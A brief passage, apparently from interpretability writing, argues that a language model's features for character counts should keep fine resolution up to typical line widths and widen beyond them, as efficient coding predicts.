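Efficient coding suggests a different scale for character counts. The count n can occur only in lines with at least n characters, so its frequency depends on how many lines are that long. Resolution should therefore stay nearly constant up to the shortest common line width and decline beyond it. The features would still widen at high counts, but how much they widen would depend on the line widths in the training text, not on a fixed rule about ratios.
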